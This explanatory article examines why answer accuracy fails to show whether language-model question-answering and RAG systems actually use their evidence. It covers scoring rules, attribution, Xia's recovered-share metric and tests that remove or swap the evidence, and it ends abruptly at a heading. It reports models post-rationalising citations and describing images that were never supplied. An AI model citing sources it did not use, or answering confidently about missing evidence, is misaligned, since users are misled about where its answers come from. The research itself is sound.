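# Answer accuracy in language-model question answering: what it does not show about the use of evidence

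## What an accuracy score counts

Question answering is the task of returning a direct answer to a question in ordinary language, whereas a search engine would return a list of pages. Most current systems use a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Some rely on the model alone, while others first give it documents. When documents are given, the answer should follow from them, because someone asking about a contract or a patient's records wants an answer from that text, not a plausible guess.

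Researchers usually judge question-answering systems by answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer matches a reference answer. Accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but a number of researchers argue that it does not show how a system handled its documents.

### One question from search to citation

The standard design for answering from documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Such a system can draw on both the evidence, meaning the passages that the search retrieves, and parametric knowledge, meaning what the model retains from training and can use without any document.

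*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives a real example in which a model is asked who plays the Joker in "Batman: The Dark Knight". The collection holds about 40,000 Wikipedia passages of roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). BM25, a word-matching formula, ranks the passages against the question, and the top five go into the model's prompt. One of them, from the article on Heath Ledger, mentions that he played the Joker in Christopher Nolan's 2008 film. Another is the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model has to find the useful sentence, identify Nolan's film as the one in the question, and write an answer with a citation at the end of each sentence. It names Heath Ledger and cites the Ledger article.

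The system searches, selects passages, reads them, reasons, answers and cites a source. Answer accuracy depends only on the answer. The score would be the same if the search had returned five cartoon summaries and the model had remembered Ledger from its training. The citation doesn't affect the score either. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the model's own answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of the cartoon summary and ran the question again. The answer was still right, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

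Harder questions take more steps to answer. In a search agent, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again. In the *BrowseComp-Plus* tests (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged more than 20 searches per question, but the accuracy score still counted only the final answer to each question.

In closed-book question answering, the model sees only the question and does not search for evidence. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which used such questions to gauge how much knowledge a model had stored. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent benchmark of this kind, with 1,000 short factual questions for models to answer without any tools. Accuracy is a sensible measure here because the model has no evidence to use or ignore.

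Other tests give the model the text. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on passages from 536 Wikipedia articles, and the answer to each question is a stretch of text from its passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", a word in the accompanying paragraph. Long-document question answering works the same way, but the text is long and mostly irrelevant, so the model has to locate the part it needs. In retrieval-augmented question answering, the system also has to search for the text. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) used SQuAD's questions but replaced the paragraphs with the whole of English Wikipedia, more than five million articles. A correct answer looks the same in both tasks, even though finding it in Wikipedia is very different from reading one paragraph.

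### How a grader decides that an answer is right

Rajpurkar and colleagues also defined the two scoring rules that became standard for short answers. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers, once punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" are gone. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as unordered bags of words and takes two fractions: precision P, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall R, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Then

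F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

SQuAD's human annotators differed on whether one answer was "monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer answer is the reference, both words of the shorter one are among its four words, not counting "the". Precision is therefore 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67, while exact match is 0. Differences like this mostly explain why people reached only 77.0% exact match on SQuAD's test set, compared with 86.8% F1.

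Such rules penalize modern models more because their answers are wordier. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) give examples such as "38 years" where the reference is a bare number. They marked 1,288 model answers by hand and compared their verdicts with the automatic ones. Exact match correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.22 on average, and F1 at 0.40. The best of three language models used as judges reached 0.85. Two of the researchers did the marking, usually one to a question, so the human verdicts are open to dispute, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

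A model judge receives the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and instructions on which differences to accept. The judge's prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, allows "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung". The judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A judge can also give the same response different grades. Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA judge grade the same responses ten times and read those whose grades varied most. One of these responses said that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, while the reference answer was 200. They now state the acceptable range for numerical questions.

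All this work improves only the measurement of whether the answer agrees with the reference. Ho and colleagues also showed their judge the source passage, but they still asked for a verdict on the answer, and they found that judging often worked best without the passage.

### Correct, supported, faithful

Other properties of an answer need their own names, and papers have not used these names consistently. The simplest is "correct", which means that the answer matches the reference, regardless of the passages.

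A claim is "supported" if the evidence states or entails it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose testing this by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source text and s is the claim. In their example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but it is fair to say that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out.

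The test deliberately does not check whether an answer is true. If the paragraph had misprinted the year of birth as 1934, an answer of "34" would be supported but incorrect. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes this possibility and its converse, a true claim that no supplied source supports. It adds that users of such systems often care more about being able to verify a claim than about correctness alone.

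*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) includes an example of the converse, a correct answer reached through an unsupported step. A model had to name the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. One passage mentioned that he began at a club called IF Brommapojkarna. The model's reasoning trace, the steps it wrote before its final answer, placed that club in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and went on to Stockholm Arlanda Airport, which is the reference answer. No passage located Bromma in Stockholm, though one weakly hinted at the connection by calling a different club a "Stockholm rival". The model had supplied the link from memory, and the human annotators marked the step as unsupported.

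A citation or a reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Some papers also use "faithful" to mean supported by the text, which often causes confusion. Pham and colleagues distinguish "context faithfulness" (the text supports the step) from "process faithfulness" (the step reflects how the model reached its answer), and a step can have either without the other. "Faithful" on its own is best kept for process faithfulness.

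*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the classic example for citations. A model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that opens by stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document to cite, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. In both cases the answer is correct, the citation supports it, and the outputs are identical, so nobody can tell the cases apart by reading the output more carefully. In the Joker case, post-rationalisation became visible only because Khan and Bhuyan altered a passage and saw the citation change.

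*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls context "sufficient" when the supplied text contains enough to give a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, the text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it also says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. A sufficient text can still lead to a wrong answer if the text itself is mistaken.

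"Evidence use" is the degree to which an answer depends on the evidence. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, defines it behaviourally, as how scores change when the evidence changes but the model, questions and scoring stay the same. For the Joker question, this would mean removing the Ledger article and asking again. If the model still names Ledger, its answer did not need the article. However, the model might have taken the name from the article when it was present and recalled it from memory only when it was absent. Xia does not claim to identify the hidden computation behind a single answer.

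### Found or not found, right or wrong

We can largely sort these cases by checking, for each question, whether the evidence needed for the answer reached the model and whether the answer was right.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence found** | The model used the evidence, or knew the answer anyway | The search worked; the failure came in reading, in reasoning or in wording the answer |
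| **Evidence not found** | Memory, a partial clue or a lucky guess | The search failed, and the model guessed or declined to answer |

Answer accuracy is the total of the left-hand column. It combines the two rows and also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of wrong answer, one of which needs a better search and the other a better reader. Refusals are counted in the right-hand column with the errors, even though Khan and Bhuyan's prompt calls for "I don't know" when the evidence is missing, and many users would want that response.

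*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports 6,000 answers, of which 2,758 failed exact match. In 1,510 of those failures, the system had read every paragraph that the benchmark labels as necessary, which would put more than half of the errors in the table's "evidence found, answer wrong" cell. But exact match also marks correct answers wrong when their wording is unexpected, so 1,510 is better read as an upper limit. The "evidence found, answer right" cell mixes answers that came from the evidence with answers that merely coincided with it, and the Berlin example belongs there in either case.

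### Ranking systems and diagnosing them

Accuracy is still useful for comparing systems. A buyer choosing between two products may only need to know which is right more often on questions like the buyer's own, and a fallible grader is good enough for that. *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, compares automatic scores with human judgement at two levels. Across whole systems, a model judge's ranking closely matched the human one, with a correlation above 0.95 in most conditions. On single answers, the correlation for model-based scores was about 0.6 to 0.8. Grading mistakes on individual answers largely cancel out over a whole test, but they still matter to someone trying to find out why one particular answer went wrong.

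An overall accuracy score is little help in finding out which part of a system failed. BrowseComp-Plus, for example, has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people have checked the evidence for every question. With BM25 as the search tool, GPT-5 answered 55.90% of the questions correctly and the older GPT-4.1 answered 14.58%. These scores rank the two systems clearly, but an engineer who had to repair the GPT-4.1 system would not know from them whether to work on the search or on the model.

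Chen and colleagues also measured retrieval, and found that the GPT-4.1 system had retrieved only 16.42% of the evidence documents. With a stronger search tool, its accuracy rose to 35.42%. When they replaced search with oracle evidence, the documents that annotators had marked as needed for the answer, accuracy reached 93.49%. Most of the errors therefore came from failing to find the documents. For the remaining 6.51% of questions, annotators confirmed that the documents contained what the answer required, so those failures came from the model rather than the search.

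Apart from the retrieval figure, these are all accuracy scores. They show where the fault lies because Chen and colleagues asked the same model the same questions with different evidence and compared the results. The complaint about accuracy concerns a single score from one ordinary run, with no other score to compare it to.

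## The argument that one score cannot identify evidence use

The argument starts from the fact that an accuracy score only totals the right answers. Counting the successful searches gives a second total, but the same two totals fit many combinations of successful or failed searches with right or wrong answers. Even a full count of each combination would show only that evidence and right answers occurred together, not that the answers depended on the evidence.

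### Two totals fit many tables

Suppose that a system answers a share a of its questions correctly, and that its search finds the needed evidence for a share r. Let x be the share of questions with the evidence found and the answer right. The other three combinations follow from these numbers:

- right without the evidence: a − x
- wrong despite the evidence: r − x
- wrong without the evidence: 1 − a − r + x

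None of these shares can be negative, so x cannot exceed a or r, and it cannot fall below a + r − 1. Hence

max(0, a + r − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(a, r),

and every value in that range gives a possible table. With a = 0.7 and r = 0.6, x can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. The middle column below shows the case where success in searching and success in answering are statistically independent.

| | x = 0.30 | x = 0.42 | x = 0.60 |
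|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found, answer right | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Evidence found, answer wrong | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Evidence not found, answer right | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| Evidence not found, answer wrong | 0% | 12% | 30% |

All three systems have the same accuracy and retrieval success, but they need different repairs. When x is 0.30, every wrong answer came after a successful search, so a better search would correct none of them. When x is 0.60, every wrong answer came after a failed search.

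The first column is arguably far-fetched, because that system is right every time the evidence is missing and only half the time when it is there. If we assume that a system is at least as accurate when it finds the evidence as when it doesn't, x must be at least a × r, or 0.42. Even then, the share of errors made with the evidence present could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Without that assumption, the width of the range for x is the smallest of a, 1 − a, r and 1 − r, so the range is narrow only when a or r is close to 0 or 1. For a system with 95% accuracy and 98% retrieval success, it is two percentage points wide.

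Retrieval can also improve without a clear change in accuracy. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran two search agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions with a wrong answer already planted in the conversation. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 6.0, so the extra documents may have helped a little or not at all.

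*RAGFlip* (2026) shows how a total can mislead without the results for individual questions. It examines replacing BM25 with newer search tools on HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly need facts from two Wikipedia articles. When BM25 had put a relevant passage in the top ten and the new tool did not, the answer got worse in only 15% to 21% of cases, depending on the tool. These low rates don't show that the model hardly needed the passages, because it had already been wrong on most of these questions with BM25's passages. Across three tools, there were 79 cases in which it had been right, and it got 76 of them wrong after the passage was lost.

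### Right answers that did not need the evidence

One response is to score the evidence along with the answer. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) write in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* that scoring answers alone "conflates two very different failure modes", bad retrieval and bad reading. They ask the model to return line numbers with its answer, and they give credit only if both are right. One of their questions is which character in a long text cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. Line 1,284 mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. The answer "Stuart" passes the ordinary test, but the joint score also requires the model to cite line 1,284.

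Checking the cited line is a stricter test, and it catches a model that answers "Stuart" but cites an irrelevant line. It doesn't show that the line produced the answer, because the model may have settled on the answer first and then found a line to justify it. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) credits retrieval with a right answer only if the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer.

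In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,391 factual questions. They gave each model five Wikipedia pages and made sure that at least one contained the answer, so r was 100%. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, answered 81.3% of the questions correctly with the pages and 40.0% without them. With the pages, 1,076 wrong answers became right and 88 right answers became wrong. So about 870 of the model's roughly 1,940 right answers with the pages were to questions it also answered correctly without them. All 1,940 belong in the "evidence found, answer right" cell, but for about 45% of them nothing shows that the evidence was needed.

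### Xia's four conditions

Xia builds the comparison into the test. The same model answers the same questions in four conditions: with no evidence, with the full text, with the passages that a search retrieves from that text, and with oracle evidence alone. If S_no, S_c and S_oracle are the scores with no evidence, in the condition of interest (full text or retrieved passages) and with oracle evidence, the recovered share is

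(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no).

The denominator is how much the score improves over having no evidence when the model gets exactly the evidence it needs. The numerator is how much it improves when the model works from a long text or search results instead. A value of 1 means the two improvements are equal, and 0 means the model did no better than with no evidence.

Two systems that both score 0.60 with retrieved passages and 0.90 with oracle evidence would be tied on an accuracy table, even if their closed-book scores differ. If the first scores 0.10 closed-book, it gains 0.50 from the retrieved passages out of a possible 0.80, a share of 0.625. If the second scores 0.50 closed-book, it gains 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, a share of 0.25.

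Xia's "joint-observability proposition" holds that nobody can determine the recovered share without observing all three scores for the same model and questions, under the same scoring rules. The proof consists of holding one familiar measure fixed while the share changes:

- The contextual score S_c can stay at 0.60 while the closed-book score varies, as in the example above.
- The gain over closed-book can stay at 0.30 while the possible gain is 0.40 for one system and 0.80 for another, giving shares of 0.75 and 0.375.
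- The distance from the oracle score can stay fixed while the closed-book score varies. The two systems that score 0.60 are both 0.30 short of their oracle scores.

Retrieval recall does not help either, because a search can find everything and the model can still answer wrongly.

The mathematical point is simple, since a quantity defined by three numbers cannot be calculated from just one of them. The more substantial claim is that the recovered share is the quantity worth knowing, and this is open to dispute. The system with a share of 0.25 may make full use of its passages and still gain no accuracy when they support answers it would have given without them. Someone deciding whether to buy a better search tool might also care more about the 0.30 that both systems could gain.

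The figures from Ross and colleagues show what the extra scores add. With the five pages, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen scored almost the same, 80.0% and 81.3%, but their closed-book scores were 51.7% and 40.0%. With only the answer-bearing page, they scored 84.0% and 87.6%. Xia's formula gives recovered shares of 0.88 for Llama and 0.87 for Qwen. More of Llama's score therefore came from memory, but the two models recovered about the same share of the gain available from the evidence. Mistral Nemo scored 47.5% closed-book, 73.9% with five pages and 84.8% with only the relevant page, which gives a share of just 0.71. It answered well from the relevant page alone but did worse when other pages were included.

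But the recovered share is also calculated from totals, so the earlier bounds apply to it too. With a closed-book score of 40.0% and an open-book score of 81.3%, the pages could have changed anywhere from none to 18.7% of the answers from right to wrong. For Qwen the actual figure was 3.7%, which Ross and colleagues could find only by comparing the results question by question.

### When the ratio breaks down

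The formula works only if S_oracle is greater than S_no. If the two are equal, it divides by zero. If S_oracle is lower, the ratio is meaningless, as happens with 16 HotpotQA questions in Xia's data. On these questions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.742 with no evidence and 0.703 with oracle evidence. It scored highest with retrieved passages, at 0.825, but the ratio for that condition is about −2.1. With the full text it scored 0.729, slightly worse than with no evidence, but the ratio is about 0.33, which would normally mean that it recovered a third of the benefit of oracle evidence. A positive but tiny denominator is almost as bad, since one or two questions can change the ratio greatly.

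Xia therefore computes the ratio within groups of similar questions, discards any group in which oracle evidence did not help, and averages over the rest. On a 200-question HotpotQA set, this removed nine or ten of the 38 groups for each of the three main models. All the removed groups consisted of comparison questions, which often name the possible answers and so are easier to guess. The averaged ratio covers only the groups in which evidence helped, and Xia reports the ordinary scores for all questions alongside it.

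Ratios can also exceed 1, because oracle evidence includes only what annotators marked as necessary, and a neighbouring sentence they left out may help. Xia limits the published values to between 0 and 1 and keeps the original values for checking.

### What the protocol found

Xia ran five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on 900 questions in all four conditions, for a total of 18,000 predictions. The questions included 200 synthetic ones about invented facts, 200 from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which, like HotpotQA, requires combining facts. The scores are word-overlap F1, and each range covers the five models.

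| | Synthetic | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, no evidence | 0.000–0.022 | 0.241–0.352 | 0.186–0.314 |
| F1, full text | 0.514–0.729 | 0.649–0.744 | 0.472–0.625 |
| F1, retrieved passages | 0.845–0.995 | 0.552–0.592 | 0.361–0.409 |
| Recovered share, full text | 0.515–0.760 | 0.719–0.906 | 0.369–0.610 |
| Recovered share, retrieved passages | 0.842–0.996 | 0.536–0.639 | 0.215–0.381 |

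Every model did better with a few retrieved passages than with the full text on the synthetic questions, but worse on the other two sets. The search explains much of this reversal, because it returned only three chunks of text, which included all the necessary passages for just 54% of the HotpotQA questions and 37% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA ones. When Xia reran the three main models with stronger search tools and 16 chunks, they still did better with the full text, but by a smaller margin, and in one case by almost nothing.

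The ordinary F1 scores already show this reversal without the ratio. The ratio is more useful for comparing models. With the full text of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-14B had nearly equal scores (0.537 and 0.549), but their recovered shares were 0.369 and 0.610, with 95% intervals that don't overlap. Gemma had scored higher with no evidence (0.314 against 0.186), so more of its final score was available without reading anything.

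There is some reason to doubt the synthetic result. In a further test with 3,200 questions, Xia varied the length of the text and the position of the evidence. Qwen2.5-14B's recovered share was 0.999 at 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. Multiplying share by length gives roughly 5,000 tokens at each of the three longer settings, and the other two models tested fit the same pattern. At 32,000 tokens, nearly all the success came from evidence in the last fifth of the text. Models may neglect the beginning of a long text, but software that silently cut off the start of the prompt would produce the same figures. Xia set a limit of 32,768 tokens and left the longest texts out of the main comparison to avoid this problem, so truncation is only a possibility. The four scores cannot rule it out, because they show that the benefit of the evidence was lost but not at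 what stage.

The study is also limited because its models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones and its questions are probably tidier than those in real use. Xia kept only HotpotQA questions whose evidence could be matched reliably to specific passages.

### Averages that hide opposite trends

All of these measures are averages, and an average over different types of question can hide opposite effects. A system might answer 80% of questions about famous people correctly from memory but only 70% with documents, because the search sometimes returns something misleading. On obscure people, documents might raise its score from 20% to 60%. If four-fifths of the test questions concern famous people, the overall score is 68% with or without documents, and retrieval appears to do nothing. With equal numbers of each, the score rises from 50% to 65%, and retrieval appears to help on all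 questions.

The figures are invented, but *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) reports this pattern in an earlier generation of models. Search results improved answers about less popular subjects and worsened answers about popular ones. Passages known to contain the answer helped in both cases, which suggests that the harm came from poor search results. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) measured how much retrieval changed answer quality on each question in three datasets. Average quality rose in all three, but answers to more than 30% of the HotpotQA questions got worse. Many of those losses must have been small, since most changes were near zero.

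The same thing happens in comparisons between systems. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, tested GPT-4o on 13,628 questions, once with the whole text in the prompt and once with retrieved material. It answered 56.3% correctly with the whole text and 49.0% with retrieval. But on a set of 158 questions based on dialogues, it got 14 right with the whole text and 38 with retrieval. Those questions are about 1% of the total, so they barely affect the overall score. This reversal also depends on the scoring method. Under a looser comparison that gives credit for partly matching answers, the whole text did slightly better on the dialogues too.

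Xia's data contain a similar reversal. The full text beat retrieved passages on HotpotQA as a whole, but two of the three main models did better with retrieved passages on the comparison questions that the ratio excludes. Each of those two models had only 16 such questions, so this could easily be chance.

Single scores can also mislead outside document-based question answering. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, examined 19 language-model benchmarks and found that some overall scores overstate how broadly a model is competent. They recommend publishing a measure of how evenly a model's performance is spread across subject areas. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) shows that two models with nearly equal overall accuracy can differ considerably from one category to the next. Splitting the score by question type is an easy remedy for this problem, but each of the resulting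 scores still combines answers drawn from memory with answers drawn from evidence.

### The case for accuracy

Accuracy is easier to measure than what its critics propose. It needs one run and a list of reference answers, whereas Xia's protocol needs four runs and passages marked as necessary. Many collections of company documents have no such markings, and producing them takes skilled people a long time.

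Accuracy is also harder to dispute than a diagnosis of why a model failed. Xia had two people read 300 failed answers and label the cause of each failure, for example whether the model had missed the evidence or had found it but failed to combine the facts. They agreed on 213. An automatic set of rules matched the final human label on only 154. Graders also disagree about whether answers are correct, but it is much easier to judge whether "Heath Ledger" matches the reference than why a model failed to give that answer, so a team that replaces accuracy with a finer diagnosis may get a less reliable measure.

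Users mostly want right answers. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol has no reason to care whether the answer came from a supplied document or from the model's training. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide for a buyer whose test questions and documents resemble those the model will handle in use.

In practice, the resemblance is often missing.

 

Companies often choose a system using public test questions and then run it on private documents that no model has seen. On such documents, the closed-book scores of the two systems that both scored 0.60 would fall to about zero. If their oracle scores stayed at 0.90 and their recovered shares carried over, the first would score about 0.56 and the second about 0.23. The shares may not carry over exactly, but the original tie does not indicate that the systems might differ at all. The same problem arises with a revised contract or an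 updated medical guideline, because a remembered answer may be out of date.

### When accuracy would be enough

Accuracy would work as a diagnostic if the recovered share equalled the ordinary score, S_c. Under the formula, the share is S_c / S_oracle when the closed-book score is zero, and it is S_c when the model also answers everything correctly from oracle evidence. Xia's synthetic questions come close to meeting both conditions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.008 with no evidence and 0.995 with oracle evidence, and its full-text score of 0.526 is almost the same as its recovered share of 0.535.

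So the questions must be ones that the model can't answer by recall or guessing but can answer once it has the right passage. The supplied text should also offer no shortcut, such as containing only one name of the kind the question asks for. To tell search failures from reading failures, the tester must also know whether the evidence reached the model. When r is 100%, x has only one possible value, and the model had the evidence for every question it got wrong.

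The first condition is hard to meet. Li and colleagues tried to meet it by removing every question that GPT-4o could answer without the text, reasoning that any later success must depend on the text. This left 71% of their original 19,188 questions. But they counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so a question stayed in the test if the model knew the answer but worded it differently. The filter also removed none of the 2,725 multiple-choice questions in one of the sets, QuALITY, although GPT-4o should have got some of them right by guessing.

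One model may be able to answer a question from memory when another cannot. On 200 questions from BABILong, a test that scatters facts through long texts, two of Xia's models scored zero without the text, while Gemma3-12B scored 0.122. Published questions and their sources can also enter the training data of later models, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* points out, so later models may be able to answer from memory questions that current models cannot. Each new model needs its own closed-book run before its accuracy on the test can count as a measure of evidence use.

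## Removing or swapping the evidence

To test whether a system needs its evidence, researchers delete, blank or replace the evidence, which can be a passage or an image, and ask the same questions again. Xia's closed-book run is one version of this test. If the answers get worse, something about the evidence mattered, but if they stay right, the result is harder to interpret.

### Reading tests without the reading

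Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on altered copies of five reading tests. Some copies replaced the passage with random text, and others paired each passage with a randomly chosen question. On one of the artificial bAbI tasks, a model that saw only the question got 91% right, compared with 93% for a model that also saw the passage. On a test of filling in missing verbs in children's stories, the question-only model did better, by 55.7% to 52.5%. Scores on SQuAD dropped sharply when either part was missing, with F1 falling from 79.1% to 4.0% without the passage and to 14.8% without the question.

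These baselines reveal clues in a test's questions because a model trained without the passage learns to use whatever is left. A system that normally gets the passage may not rely on those clues, so testers also need to rerun that system with the passage removed or swapped.

Questions that combine several facts have a similar weakness. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, examined HotpotQA, which in its standard form supplies ten paragraphs with each question, the two it was written from and eight others. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. The reader is meant to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can skip the first step.

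Min and colleagues tested HotpotQA with a model that read each paragraph separately and so couldn't combine facts from different paragraphs. It reached an F1 of 67, when the best systems scored just under 70. People didn't always need to combine facts either. On 200 questions, graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when one of the two labeled as necessary was missing. When Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions by hand, they judged that only 27 needed both paragraphs. HotpotQA's labels therefore often mark a paragraph as necessary when the question can be answered without it, which also affects later studies that use the labels.

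Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested for reasoning more directly in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, and found that leading models answered HotpotQA questions correctly but failed many of their component questions. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) defines a test that runs a model twice, each time with a different one of the two supporting facts deleted, and checks whether a trivial rule can combine the two outputs into the right answer. If it can, the model did not need to connect the facts. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes a dataset designed to prevent models from answering without connecting the facts, in which the answer to each component question appears inside the next one.

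### Visual questions without the images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, applied the test to recent commercial models that accept images. They wrote a set of 200 questions about images, called Phantom-0, with ten questions in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and circuit diagrams. They sent the models these questions with no image attached, then used GPT-5 to check each response for any sign of doubt or mention of the missing image. They counted a response with neither as a "mirage".

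The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a number for a nonexistent Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat products.

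Phantom-0 has no reference answers, so it can't show what mirages do to accuracy. For that, Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3) on six established benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. They define the mirage score as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, with individual benchmarks ranging from 60% to 99%. Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them.

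They also give counts from a procedure for cleaning the questions, for three models on three of the benchmarks. Each table cell shows accuracy without images, calculated from those counts, followed by accuracy with images.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
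| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

The mirage scores calculated from these figures range from 47% to 75% and average 63%. On MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images than it scored without them, which contradicts the claim about every pairing. The counts may come from separate runs, but the newest of the three models clearly gained the most from the images.

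### Guessing, and being told to guess

The mirage score also gives credit for luck. The questions they took from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, all had yes/no answers, so a model that scores 80% with the images and tosses a coin without them would have a mirage score of about 62.5%. The prompts made guessing likely, because they required an answer to every question in both conditions. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies:

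(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

For one small model, the uncorrected ratios on two visual benchmarks were similar, at 0.83 and 0.85, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. Asadi and colleagues describe their MMMU-Pro questions as having four options, so c is 0.25. With the correction, GPT-5.1's score on that benchmark falls from 63% to 45%, which is still a large share but well below the headline range.

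They also trained Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On held-out questions it outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this result, and the model never received an image, so the questions and answer options must contain enough clues to produce a score this high. This is a modern version of the 2018 question-only baseline and has the same limit. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 examples of how the benchmark pairs questions with answers, and the other models may not have either, so their scores need not come from the same clues.

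Benchmark designers often look for such clues by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro when told to guess. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it scored lower when told to guess in 23, higher in five and the same in two.

They suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told the image is missing. They did not look inside the model, and the extra sentence also asked it to explain its choice, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, a tester who tells the model that the evidence is missing gets a lower score without it, which makes the evidence appear to contribute more.

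Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without images. This removed 77% of MicroVQA. However, if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so many of the deleted questions may have been sound. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Those questions were evidently hard for GPT-5.1 for reasons besides needing the images. The researchers recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

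### Newer models and wrong images

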